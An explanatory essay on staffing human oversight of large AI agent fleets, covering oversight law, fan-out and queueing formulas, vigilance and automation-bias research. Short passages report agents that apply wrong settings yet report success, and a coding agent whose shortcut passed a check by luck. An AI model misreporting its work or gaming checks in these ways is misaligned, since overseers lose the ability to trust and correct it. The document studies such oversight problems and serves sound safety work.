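Most official advice on agents in critical systems is voluntary. In December 2025, US and Australian cyber-security agencies and their partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switchgear. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for the AI's failure, and they caution against letting language models make safety decisions. The principles are not legally binding and don't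 set a staffing level. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but the article doesn't apply yet. Singapore has a framework specifically for agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that this framework allocates responsibility inside and outside the organisation that deploys them.

The same paper lists several binding rules. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires deployers to explain, when asked, their risk controls and how they handle incidents. US federal agencies must appoint a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of their AI uses. An inventory is a sensible first step towards a supervision ratio, but a single entry such as "network maintenance" could cover a few agents or thousands.

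Under the AI Act, a bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically satisfies Article 26's monitoring duty, so how it must supervise its agents depends largely on how financial regulators interpret those older rules.

General law also applies where there is no AI law. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations can no longer claim they couldn't foresee an agent exceeding its instructions, because so many such incidents are public. On this view, a responsible director must limit the authority of any agents they deploy and keep a way to revoke it. California makes a related claim in a lawsuit filed in November 2026, alleging that OpenAI developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A ruling could eventually show what a court considers adequate, but negligence law mostly applies after harm has occurred, so it gives very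 little guidance to a hospital planning next month's night shifts.

### Can duties written for one system govern a fleet?

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 14 assumes too readily that people can understand a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. Both assumptions become doubtful when agents hand work to other agents and act faster than people can read. The paper also notes that a provider that builds agents on another company's model has to explain the agents' limitations to the deployer, but the Act doesn't require the model's maker to disclose enough for the provider to do this well.

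The objection about real-time understanding is strong, as the earlier figure of 3,000 people for one busy fleet illustrates. The paper's objection to stop functions, that someone must specify the triggers in advance, is weaker because it applies only to automatic shutdowns. A person can press a stop button in response to something nobody anticipated, if they notice it in time.

*Law at the Speed of AI* raises another problem, delegation. In common law, a human agent generally may not pass on authority without the principal's consent, because the principal chose that agent for their judgement. The rule doesn't apply to software, but the paper suggests that the reason for it may apply even more strongly, since AI agents can create sub-agents faster than anyone can review them. If each of the 50 network agents starts 20 helpers, the engineer becomes responsible for 1,050 agents without anyone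 having decided that this is acceptable.

The paper proposes that the responsible person make the judgement beforehand, much as an investor sets the prices at which to buy and sell. Software then checks each action against written clauses and refers only unresolved cases to a person. If too many cases accumulate, the agents' permissions shrink or a second approver must step in. This resembles the trading rules and has the same weakness. An agent could stay under its spending limit and deal only with approved customers while misleading every one of them about prices. The paper also promotes its authors' own system, and they have not yet measured how well it works.

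There is still a good case for flexible duties. The Act's high-risk category includes a pressure sensor and a tool that translates between public-transport drivers and their control centre, and no single ratio would suit both. A cap of 50 agents per supervisor would also apply equally to the quiet network fleet and the busy one. A company could easily evade the cap by merging 50 agents into one and reporting a ratio of one to one. And if operators hired people just to meet the cap, they might get more approvals without more scrutiny.

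These are good arguments against one ratio for everybody, but they don't justify having no numbers. The EU's trading rule fixes the five-second alert and lets each firm choose most of its own limits. Regulators could similarly require each operator of a critical system to set its own supervision ratio, coverage and response times, and to defend them with evidence. To judge whether an operator's figures were reasonable, regulators would need to know how many agents one person can supervise.

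## How many agents can one person supervise?

How many agents one person can supervise depends mainly on how often each agent needs attention and how long the person must spend on it each time. More than twenty years ago, robotics researchers who wanted one operator to run several robots turned this into a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working effectively at once.

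### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", which is roughly how long it can do useful work while its operator ignores it. Say a machine works unattended for time N and then needs a person's attention for time I. A full cycle lasts N + I, and the machine occupies the person for I of it, so

fan-out = (N + I) / I

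If N is 30 minutes and I is 3 minutes, fan-out is 33 / 3, or 11. The operator helps one machine for three minutes, spends the next 30 minutes on the ten others, and gets back to the first machine just as it needs help again.

Under this formula, faster agents can lower fan-out without increasing output. Suppose a new model does the same jobs ten times as quickly but still needs three minutes of help after each one. N falls from 30 minutes to 3, and fan-out falls from 11 to 2. Output stays the same because each job still takes three minutes of the supervisor's attention, which limits the fleet to 20 jobs an hour. One supervisor can support more work only if agents do more on their own before needing help, or if helping them takes less time.

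Eleven is also an upper limit, since it assumes that machines need help one at a time and that the operator loses no time switching between them. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) splits interaction time into four parts: looking over the machines and choosing one, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. The first two parts probably take longer as the number of machines grows. If they raise I from 3 minutes to 5, fan-out drops to 7.

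Machines also have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add a waiting time W to the formula:

fan-out = N / (I + W) + 1

With the original 30 and 3 minutes and an average wait of 5 minutes, this gives 30 / (3 + 5) + 1, or a little under 5. A machine waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has lost track of the overall situation and doesn't know the machine needs help.

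Fan-out also depends on how much the supervisor trusts the agents. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure N by letting robots run alone until they got stuck, but this consistently overestimated how long people would leave them alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they doubted it could handle longer ones. A supervisor who checks each agent after 10 minutes, although it could have run for 30, has a fan-out of about 4.

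### Eight people and 18 simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the idea with a computer game. Players dragged goals around a maze, and simulated robots tried to reach them. The screen hid every part of the maze that no robot had visited, and the task was to touch ten hidden targets as quickly as possible. The researchers gave each player 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to manage, and counted how many were moving on average. (Some of the paid volunteers in earlier trials had put in little effort, so the main tests were races with cash prizes.)

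Eight players ran eight races each. They kept an average of 1.5 robots moving with the simplest type, which stopped at any obstacle, 2.9 with robots that could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 with robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles. In a second competition with fewer obstacles, players kept an average of 9.1 of the planning robots moving.

The averages depended heavily on the set-up. A lower screen resolution, which forced players to scroll, cut the average for planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. Making the bouncing robots five times as fast cut their average from 4.4 to 1.6. With the fastest simple robots, the average was 0.9, so players couldn't keep even one robot busy all the time.

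Olsen and Wood's paper does not report measuring a plateau, the point beyond which adding robots brings diminishing returns. It sketches what a plateau would look like and says that finding one would take too many trials. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) nevertheless summarises the work as finding a plateau at about eight robots. The measured averages range from 0.9 to 9.1, and even this range is probably more useful as a warning against universal limits than as a guide to staffing.

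In Becker and colleagues' online game, one player could control hundreds of robots because none had to be managed individually. A single command moved all the robots in the same direction, and players used it to push an object through a maze with between 1 and 500 robots. They finished fastest with around 130. In a related test, players did better when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot. A fleet supervisor may likewise do better with a summary than with 1,000 separate displays when the task is to steer the whole group, but a summary is a poor way to find one agent that has gone wrong.

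### From four drones to a hundred

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment is closer to real supervision. Twelve people, nine of them reserve trainees or serving officers, each oversaw four simulated military drones. The drones flew planned routes on their own, and the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. This occurred seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in another. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is a form of supervision by exception.

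The researchers found that dealing with a drone took 82 seconds on average, waiting in a queue behind another drone took 35 seconds, and waiting because the operator hadn't noticed a problem took 264 seconds. When they put these delays into the fan-out formula for the busier session, the estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%. The smallest drop was at the highest level of automation, where operators only had to step in by exception.

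One form of computer assistance, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to avoid them, seems to have backfired. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the result could be due to chance, and the paper warns against generalising. But an engineer on the night network might have the same trouble with a sophisticated new dashboard.

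Later studies report far larger numbers. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines field exercises at US Army training sites in which one commander directed a mixed swarm of ground and air vehicles. According to IEEE Spectrum, the swarm had more than 100 vehicles, and commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one demanding multiday exercise. The researchers estimated workload from wearable sensors. According to Oregon State University, the estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

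A swarm works towards a common objective, so a commander can follow one mission instead of 100 unrelated jobs. That probably explains much of the difference from the earlier drone experiment. The 3% figure measures strain on the commander, and a relaxed commander may still have missed a vehicle doing the wrong thing.

The most direct challenge to fan-out comes from the drone-delivery company Wing. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) had working pilots use Wing's simulator for an hour at a time, first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and later with 80 to 100. The simulations included nearby aircraft and bad weather. The pilots' estimated workload didn't differ significantly between the conditions and mostly stayed in the normal range, and they remained well aware of the situation. The report concludes that the results "debunk" the theory that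 more drones make pilots perform worse.

That claim is too strong, because the busiest condition seems to have involved only six pilots, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference. Every pilot also supervised the large fleet in the second session, after an hour's practice with the small one. Wing was a partner in the research and has an interest in the result.

The study does add to the case against judging supervision only by the number of agents per person. Wing's drones handle most events themselves, and when the weather turned, the pilot was expected to pause the whole operation, which is one decision whether 25 or 100 drones are flying. An AI agent that asks its supervisor separately about every awkward customer or faulty mast creates much more work.

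These studies do not provide ready values of N and I for AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the study of developers discussed earlier, interviewed 17 people, 12 of them from one company, about fairly small tasks that left real-time monitoring optional. Simulating the supervisor costs less than studying real people, but it is risky. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tests how well agents get information from a human operator, recorded 321 replies from 19 people and found that a language model with a simple prompt did not answer the way people did. An organisation that wants to know its fan-out will have to time its own staff.

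### A team and a queue

A fleet of 1,000 agents needs a team of supervisors. If each agent asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes three minutes to handle, the fleet produces 100 requests, or five hours of work, every hour. The fan-out formula gives about 200 agents per person, or a team of five.

Five people would be busy every minute of the shift. Requests don't arrive at even intervals, so a backlog would form whenever several came close together, and the team would have no spare time to clear it.

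Queueing theory, which telephone companies developed to decide how many lines and operators they needed, gives a better estimate. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, applies it to agents' requests for help. With c people who can each handle μ requests an hour, and λ requests arriving each hour,

average wait = (chance of having to wait) / (c × μ − λ)

The average wait is the chance of having to wait divided by the team's spare capacity. The standard Erlang C formula gives that chance, assuming that requests arrive at random and independently, and that some take much longer than others. Here, 100 requests arrive per hour (λ) and each person can handle 20 per hour (μ). Six people can handle 120 requests per hour, which leaves spare capacity for 20. A request then has a 59% chance of having to wait, and the average wait is 0.59 / 20 hours, or about 1.8 minutes. With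 eight people, the chance is 17% and the average wait is about 10 seconds.

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait | Time to clear 200 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | Never |
| 6 | 83% | 1.8 minutes | 10 hours |
| 7 | 71% | 29 seconds | 5 hours |
| 8 | 63% | 10 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 10 | 50% | About 1 second | 2 hours |
| 25 | 20% | Practically none | 30 minutes |

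Waits shrink so quickly because the average wait is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the team is busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) sets out this factor for a single team working through one queue. It is 1 for a team that is busy half the time, 5 at 83%, and 19 at 95%. A manager who gradually cuts a team's idle time may therefore see no harm until the last few cuts, when waits rise sharply.

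Agents wait longer when some requests take much more time than others. If 19 requests in 20 take two minutes and the other one takes 22, the average is still three minutes. But the same paper's formula gives waits about three times as long as if every request took exactly three minutes, because other agents have to wait behind the long ones.

Spare capacity also helps operators perform well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. On an ordinary day, a team of six would exceed that level, while a team of eight would be well below it.

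*SARC* also sets a deadline for each answer, based on how long people have to undo the action before the damage compounds. A request still unanswered at the deadline counts as refused. This makes sense for a payment, which can usually wait until morning, but less so for a phone mast that has stopped carrying calls, because refusing the repair prolongs the fault.

### When 200 agents ask at once

The waits in the table assume that agents need help independently, but copies of one model often need it at the same time. For example, a software update could change the wording of a common alarm, causing 200 of the 1,000 agents to stop and ask for help in the same minute.

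*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates mixed teams of people and agents, tracks such a backlog with simple bookkeeping:

new backlog = old backlog + new requests − requests handled

Eight people handle 160 requests an hour, while the rest of the fleet keeps producing about 100. The backlog therefore shrinks by about 60 an hour, so clearing all 200 requests takes about 3.3 hours, or about 2.9 if the waiting agents ask nothing new in the meantime. If the team answers requests in order, the last of the 200 agents waits 75 minutes, and so does an agent that asks about something unrelated and much more urgent a moment later.

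The ten-second average doesn't reflect this. A team that looks generously staffed on normal days can fall hours behind after a single shared trigger, which is also when a fleet is likely to do the most harm. If each request had to be answered within 15 minutes, eight people would answer 40 of the 200 in time. Clearing all of them within half an hour would take 25 people, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary shift. The backlog may also lead to more requests. One assumption of the software-team simulation is that agents ask for help more often as technical debt, the accumulated problems left by hasty work, builds up.

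Few organisations will pay 20 people to sit idle in case of a surge. They could instead keep staff on call, or have agents wait in a safe state until somebody is free. Because the agents are copies, software could also group identical requests. If all 200 agents send the same question, one person can answer it once, which may cut ten hours of work to a few minutes. But a hurried wrong answer would also go to all 200, including any whose problem only looked the same.

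### Choosing which agent to help

When requests for help outnumber people, the order in which they are answered matters a great deal. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for robots that learn from the people who help them. At each moment, its software gives every robot a priority score and sends free people to the robots with the highest scores. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching, and a robot with a score of zero gets no help even if somebody is free.

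The researchers' preferred score was based on whether a robot was stuck, how uncertain it was about its next move, and how likely it was to get stuck soon. Early in training, though, the software was designed to leave stuck robots idle. The robots were so poor at the task that rescuing them would have taken up all the human help, so people demonstrated the task to a few robots instead. All the robots ran the same control program, so teaching one improved the rest.

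The team tested this on 100 simulated robots doing tasks such as walking and turning a cube by hand, and on four real robot arms with two remote helpers. They scored each method by the fleet's performance per unit of human effort. At best, the new method scored 8.8 times higher than the alternatives, which included choosing robots at random. Dropping a simulated cube does little harm, but a hospital could not leave a failing agent idle while a supervisor helped another that offered a better teaching opportunity.

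Helping the most urgent case first isn't always best. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) studies farm robots that a person has to walk to and free. Going to one robot changes the distance to all the others, so the best choice for a single robot can be a bad one for the fleet. The paper's software plans a whole route, weighing how much further each robot would get if rescued against the walking time. An engineer who has to drive to broken masts faces the same problem.

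Recent work on AI agents has moved from who should get help first to which cases should reach a person at all. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a shared pool of human experts and assigns each case sent to them a fixed penalty for the review and a penalty for delay that rises as the queue lengthens. A doubtful case worth reviewing when the queue is short may therefore not be worth reviewing during a surge. But if operators count only the delay and ignore the harm a mistake could do, their agents will get the least scrutiny when many of them are in trouble.

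*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) accounts for approval fatigue and finds that, beyond some point, sending more cases to people makes the system less safe. That point depends on the model used, so the general pattern is more useful than any exact setting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with a consistent result. Sending people selected cases caught about 15% more true problems than spreading their attention over everything, with false alarms held at 1%.

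### Adding a supervisory agent

Another way to stretch human attention is to put an AI agent between the person and the fleet. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, analyses this with the economics of employment contracts. A designer pays a team of n agents according to the team's measured output. The measurement is noisy, and its error (the variance, in statistical terms) is

G(n) × σ² / m

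where σ² is the basic noise, G(n) rises with team size, and m is the effort that a supervisory agent puts into monitoring. More monitoring gives a more accurate picture of what the team is achieving.

The crucial assumption is that G(n) grows faster than the team. If G(n) = n², which the model allows, doubling the team makes the error four times as large, and the supervisory agent has to put in four times the effort to keep the measurement equally accurate. But if its incentive stays the same, in the model it only doubles its effort, so the designer's measurement of the team becomes less accurate as the team grows.

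Whether G(n) behaves like this depends on how agents fail. The total variance would grow in proportion to n if their errors were independent, but with n² if they all made the same error. Ray justifies the assumption by arguing that agents that learn and coordinate are hard to judge, but for fleets of copies of the same agent, correlated failure is perhaps a better reason to accept it.

Ray's main conclusion is that designers should respond to noisier measurement much more by changing team size than by changing the agents' rewards. In the version without a supervisory agent, and with G(n) = n², making the measurement four times as noisy halves the best team size. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should supervise the best workers.

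The model isn't based on data, and its agents aren't much like today's AI agents. They are identical, dislike risk, and choose how hard to work based on pay. The supervisory agent is also self-interested and needs an incentive to monitor. Low pay doesn't explain why a language model changes the wrong antenna setting. The model also deals with measuring output, while the operator of a critical system mostly needs to catch rare and dangerous actions.

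In principle, one person could oversee 1,000 agents by directly watching only 20 supervisory agents, each of which watches 50 others. But the person would then depend on the supervisory agents to report trouble, and if those agents run on the same model as the workers, they may misread the same alarm the workers did.

### Agents that fail without asking

Fan-out and the queue both measure time from when a machine needs help, which in practice usually means when it asks or visibly stops. Many failures of AI agents involve neither. An agent that applies the wrong setting and reports success keeps working, so the records show a long N. An agent that never asks for anything would have an infinite fan-out. An operator could therefore improve every number in the table above just by instructing its agents to ask less often.

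*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team of robots exploring underground with one human supervisor. In the first field deployment, the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found. They didn't request help, and the supervisor happened to notice the errors.

Finding silent failures means checking agents that seem fine, which takes up the same working hours. The team of eight has three hours of spare time between them in every hour. If they used all of it for three-minute spot checks, they could make 60 an hour and check all 1,000 agents in about 17 hours. A silent fault would then last about eight hours on average before anyone looked, and the team would have no slack for ordinary requests. If they stayed below the 70% level at which operators start to perform worse, they could make only 12 checks an hour, and a full round would take about three and a half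 days. Both figures assume that a three-minute check is enough for a person to see a fault.

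## How reliably do people notice when an automated system goes wrong?

People miss many visible faults, especially when faults are rare, when they have been monitoring for a long time, or when the machine is usually right. A supervisor who spends three minutes checking an agent's record may therefore miss a mistake that the record plainly shows. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests and jobs such as baggage screening, because researchers have done far fewer measurements of people who review AI agents.

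### The first half hour

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth built. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. People watched for up to two hours and reported the skips.

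After the first half hour they missed far more skips, and their performance did not recover during the session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance completely. Telling people to be on high alert because an aircraft was entering a danger zone made no difference. A phone message urging them to try harder helped, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute this to the interruption rather than the encouragement. Klein and Feltmate also describe an early study in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

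With a harder task, the decline appears within minutes. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), 595 students watched a stream of characters, each shown for 40 milliseconds, and were asked to press a key for every 0 but not for a D or a backward D. After each of five blocks in the nine-minute task, about half the students saw their accuracy on screen for ten seconds, while the others had a ten-second pause without a score. On the study's fitted trend, detection fell by about 13 percentage points between the first and last blocks among students who saw no score, but by only two or three points among those who did. Since both groups paused, the pause alone can't explain the difference.

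Feedback is a simple remedy only when somebody knows the right answers. The experimenters knew where every 0 was, but nobody on the night network knows which of the agents' repairs are wrong, which is why the repairs need checking.

### Missing a fault or hesitating to report it

A falling detection rate can mean that people no longer see the difference between a fault and normal activity, or that they see something odd but have become more reluctant to report it. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as hits:

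sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Suppose an engineer begins a shift by catching 80% of faults and wrongly flagging 10% of good repairs, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. By the end she catches 60% and wrongly flags 3%, and d′ is still about 2.1. She can tell faults from good repairs as well as before, but she now wants stronger evidence before she flags one.

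Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on, comes from growing caution about reporting signals or from falling sensitivity to them. Klein and Feltmate describe a traditional compromise, in which caution explains most of the decline when events come slowly, and sensitivity also falls when they come fast. Recent work has challenged the claim about fast events. Klein and Feltmate also point to a simpler possibility, that people look away or start thinking about something else, which reduces both hits and false alarms.

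The remedy depends on why a failure goes unreported. An operator can make engineers less hesitant to raise an alarm by not punishing false ones, but that won't help an engineer who has stopped monitoring the system.

The clock test also resembles only some of a supervisor's work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes watching for brief signals from examining an image that stays on screen until the examiner moves on. Watching a live display of 50 agents is like the clock test, while reviewing the night's changes in the morning is more like reading an X-ray. However, people also miss rare things in still images, even when they have unlimited time to look.

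### Faults that hardly ever occur

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Trained staff have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity may not explain all of these misses, since tumours and weapons can be hard to see even when they are common.

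People may miss rare targets because they give up each search sooner when they seldom find anything, or because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

Making people search harder has mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review the attempts.

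| What researchers tried | What happened to rare targets |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they could answer | People still missed more of them |
| Showing half the items at a time | People still missed more of them |
| Showing people which areas they had not looked at | People did not search more thoroughly |
| Filming people as they searched | People found more targets overall, but rarity did as much damage as before |
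| Having two people search | Studies disagree |
| Asking which item looks most like the target | The problem disappeared, but people picked out something in every image |
| Then asking whether that item really is the target | The problem came back |

The first row is evidence against approval screens that grey out the "approve" button for a few seconds. Monetary rewards work better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, though how often a target appeared still affected performance more than its reward did.

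### Planting faults on purpose

If people miss faults because they seldom see any, an organisation can add artificial ones. Many countries require airports to do this with software that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of travellers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 images, with feedback on each, helped students detect more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. For half the students, every added image contained a T. The others saw the added images together in the middle of the session, with a T in half of them, and this worked about equally well.

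The benefit was narrow, though. When people searched for both a T and an O, they improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the image. An operator that plants wrong antenna settings may therefore improve detection of those errors but few others. It also can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

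Chen and Howe (2016) report more discouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared planting targets with the Australian practice of having two radiologists read each breast scan. Real targets appeared in 4% of their images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. In the version with imitation tumours, people caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets) stayed about the same. Only 13 or 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, so the experiments could have missed a modest gain. Still, Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

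More false alarms may be acceptable in a hospital with few scans, but they create a lot of extra work in a fleet. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 actions that include ten faults. If planting faults raises detection from 70% to 80% and false alarms from 1% to 2%, the reviewer catches one more fault and investigates about 100 more harmless actions. Network-security analysts already do a lot of this work. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes them investigating alerts one by one, most of them false.

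Operators can also use planted faults to measure how well supervisors detect problems. If a supervisor catches 35 of 50 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 57% to 83%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, or so frequent that they keep the supervisor unusually alert.

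### Believing the machine

Even a well-rested reviewer can accept a bad proposal simply because a machine made it, or do nothing because the system raised no alarm. This is called automation bias, and EU law will require overseers of high-risk systems to be aware of it.

To measure it, researchers have to know how people would have done alone:

effect of bad advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

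If engineers choose the wrong setting 10% of the time when they diagnose a fault themselves, but 40% of the time when an agent has already proposed that wrong setting, the proposal adds 30 percentage points to the error rate. An organisation that counts only wrong approvals would mistakenly attribute all 40 points to the proposal.

Mitchell and colleagues connect automation bias with anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. They cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experts also rely on AI too much, particularly just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer works in an unfamiliar programming language. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues from other people's research and gives no error rates for people approving agents'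 actions. It makes a good case that the bias exists, but the 30 points in the example could be five or 50 in a real control room.

They propose having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This should reduce anchoring, but the engineer then has to diagnose every fault herself, which uses up most of the time the agent saved. The extra work makes more sense for a change to emergency-call routing than for a routine restart. They also suggest making reviewers justify their decisions, with prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They tested neither idea on people supervising agents. They mention early evidence that users dislike systems designed to curb over-reliance, so staff may well give perfunctory answers such as "looks fine".

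### Why a better agent is harder to check

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The findings on rare targets add another reason. If the figures from Wolfe's experiment carry over to agents, they could be used to estimate roughly how large the effect might be.

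| | Poor agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty actions | 5,000 | 100 |
| Share of faults the reviewer misses | 7% | 30% |
| Faults that get through | 350 | 30 |

The better agent is safer, since the reviewer misses 30 of its faults, compared with 350 of the poor agent's. Although it makes 50 times fewer mistakes, the number missed falls only about 12-fold. A manager who measured the reviewer on the poor agent would expect seven missed faults, about a quarter of the actual number. Real agents may have fault rates well below those tested in this experiment. At one fault in 10,000 actions, a reviewer checking one action a minute would go about 20 eight-hour shifts between faults.

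Developers fix crashes and absurd answers first because they are easy to notice. The errors that remain are likely to be less obvious because they look like good work.

### Wrong answers that looked right

Passi and Singh found examples of such errors in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The staff set a task, run an agent and then examine its output and records, rather than watching it live.

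In one task, researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and the agent had to work out how fast the flies moved in each condition. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. The same method could have given a badly wrong answer with another group of flies.

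The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, had a quick check for a different task, in which the agent had to label when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong early on. This check is good because it takes seconds and draws on an expert's knowledge of flies, but it can't catch a subtler fault that Ryo described. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between these programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The labels are then wrong, but the code still runs and the lines on the graph still alternate.

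Reading the whole record is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. That is about half an hour's reading for a task much simpler than a network repair. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation can be incomplete or wrong.

The fieldwork covers only a few cases from one laboratory, so it can't show how often reviewers miss faults of this kind. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Unlike a night engineer, the reviewers were experts who had designed the tasks, knew roughly what the answers should be and had no failing network to attend to.

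### Losing the skill and the picture

A half-hour break can restore an operator's attention, but not a skill the operator has stopped using. In 1983, Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The machine takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the rare emergencies, which need the most practice.

People also lose track of what is happening now. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, and it can happen within one session. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, operators took about three times as long to notice that a drone needed attention as they took to deal with it. The session lasted half an hour, too short for their skills to fade, but they had stopped following that drone.

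The evidence on skill loss from AI agents is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite people's own reports of declining ability and brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing essays is very different from running a network, and brain recordings don't show whether someone can still diagnose a fault. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect a harder adjustment, but it doesn't prove that skills will decline.

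Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people, partly to maintain their skills. If the night network's 50 agents together make 50 repairs a day, reserving 6% would leave three for the engineers to do by hand, or about two a week for each engineer on a team of ten. Nobody has established whether that is enough. It would be sensible to include difficult repairs, since easy ones would maintain only the skills they require.

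### When approvals become a reflex

Reid and colleagues describe how these problems combine in "oversight saturation". Agents produce more work than people can review, so reviewers begin to trust the output and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests weaken their judgement until they approve by reflex. Eventually they disengage and lose the knowledge they would need to object. This can happen long before a serious failure, while the approval records still look normal.

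Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later versions will produce more of them. This is plausible, but they give no example of a deployed agent that changed this way.

Neither work measures how many faulty actions reviewers let through. The developers interviewed in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* described skimming, but interviews can't show how many mistakes they missed.

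Approval records alone can't establish whether reviewers still notice faults. If reviewers used to reject 5% of an agent's proposals and now reject 1%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Planting faults can help distinguish the two. If reviewers still catch 80% of the planted faults, the agent has probably improved, but if they now catch only 40%, the reviewers have got worse. Reid et al. and Mitchell et al. both recommend such tests. Mitchell et al. also suggest checking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, but warn that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer can leave a proposal open for three minutes without reading it.

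They also recommend rotating staff between tasks, including between work with and without AI. There is good evidence that breaks help, at least during live monitoring, but not that switching from one approval queue to another is restful.

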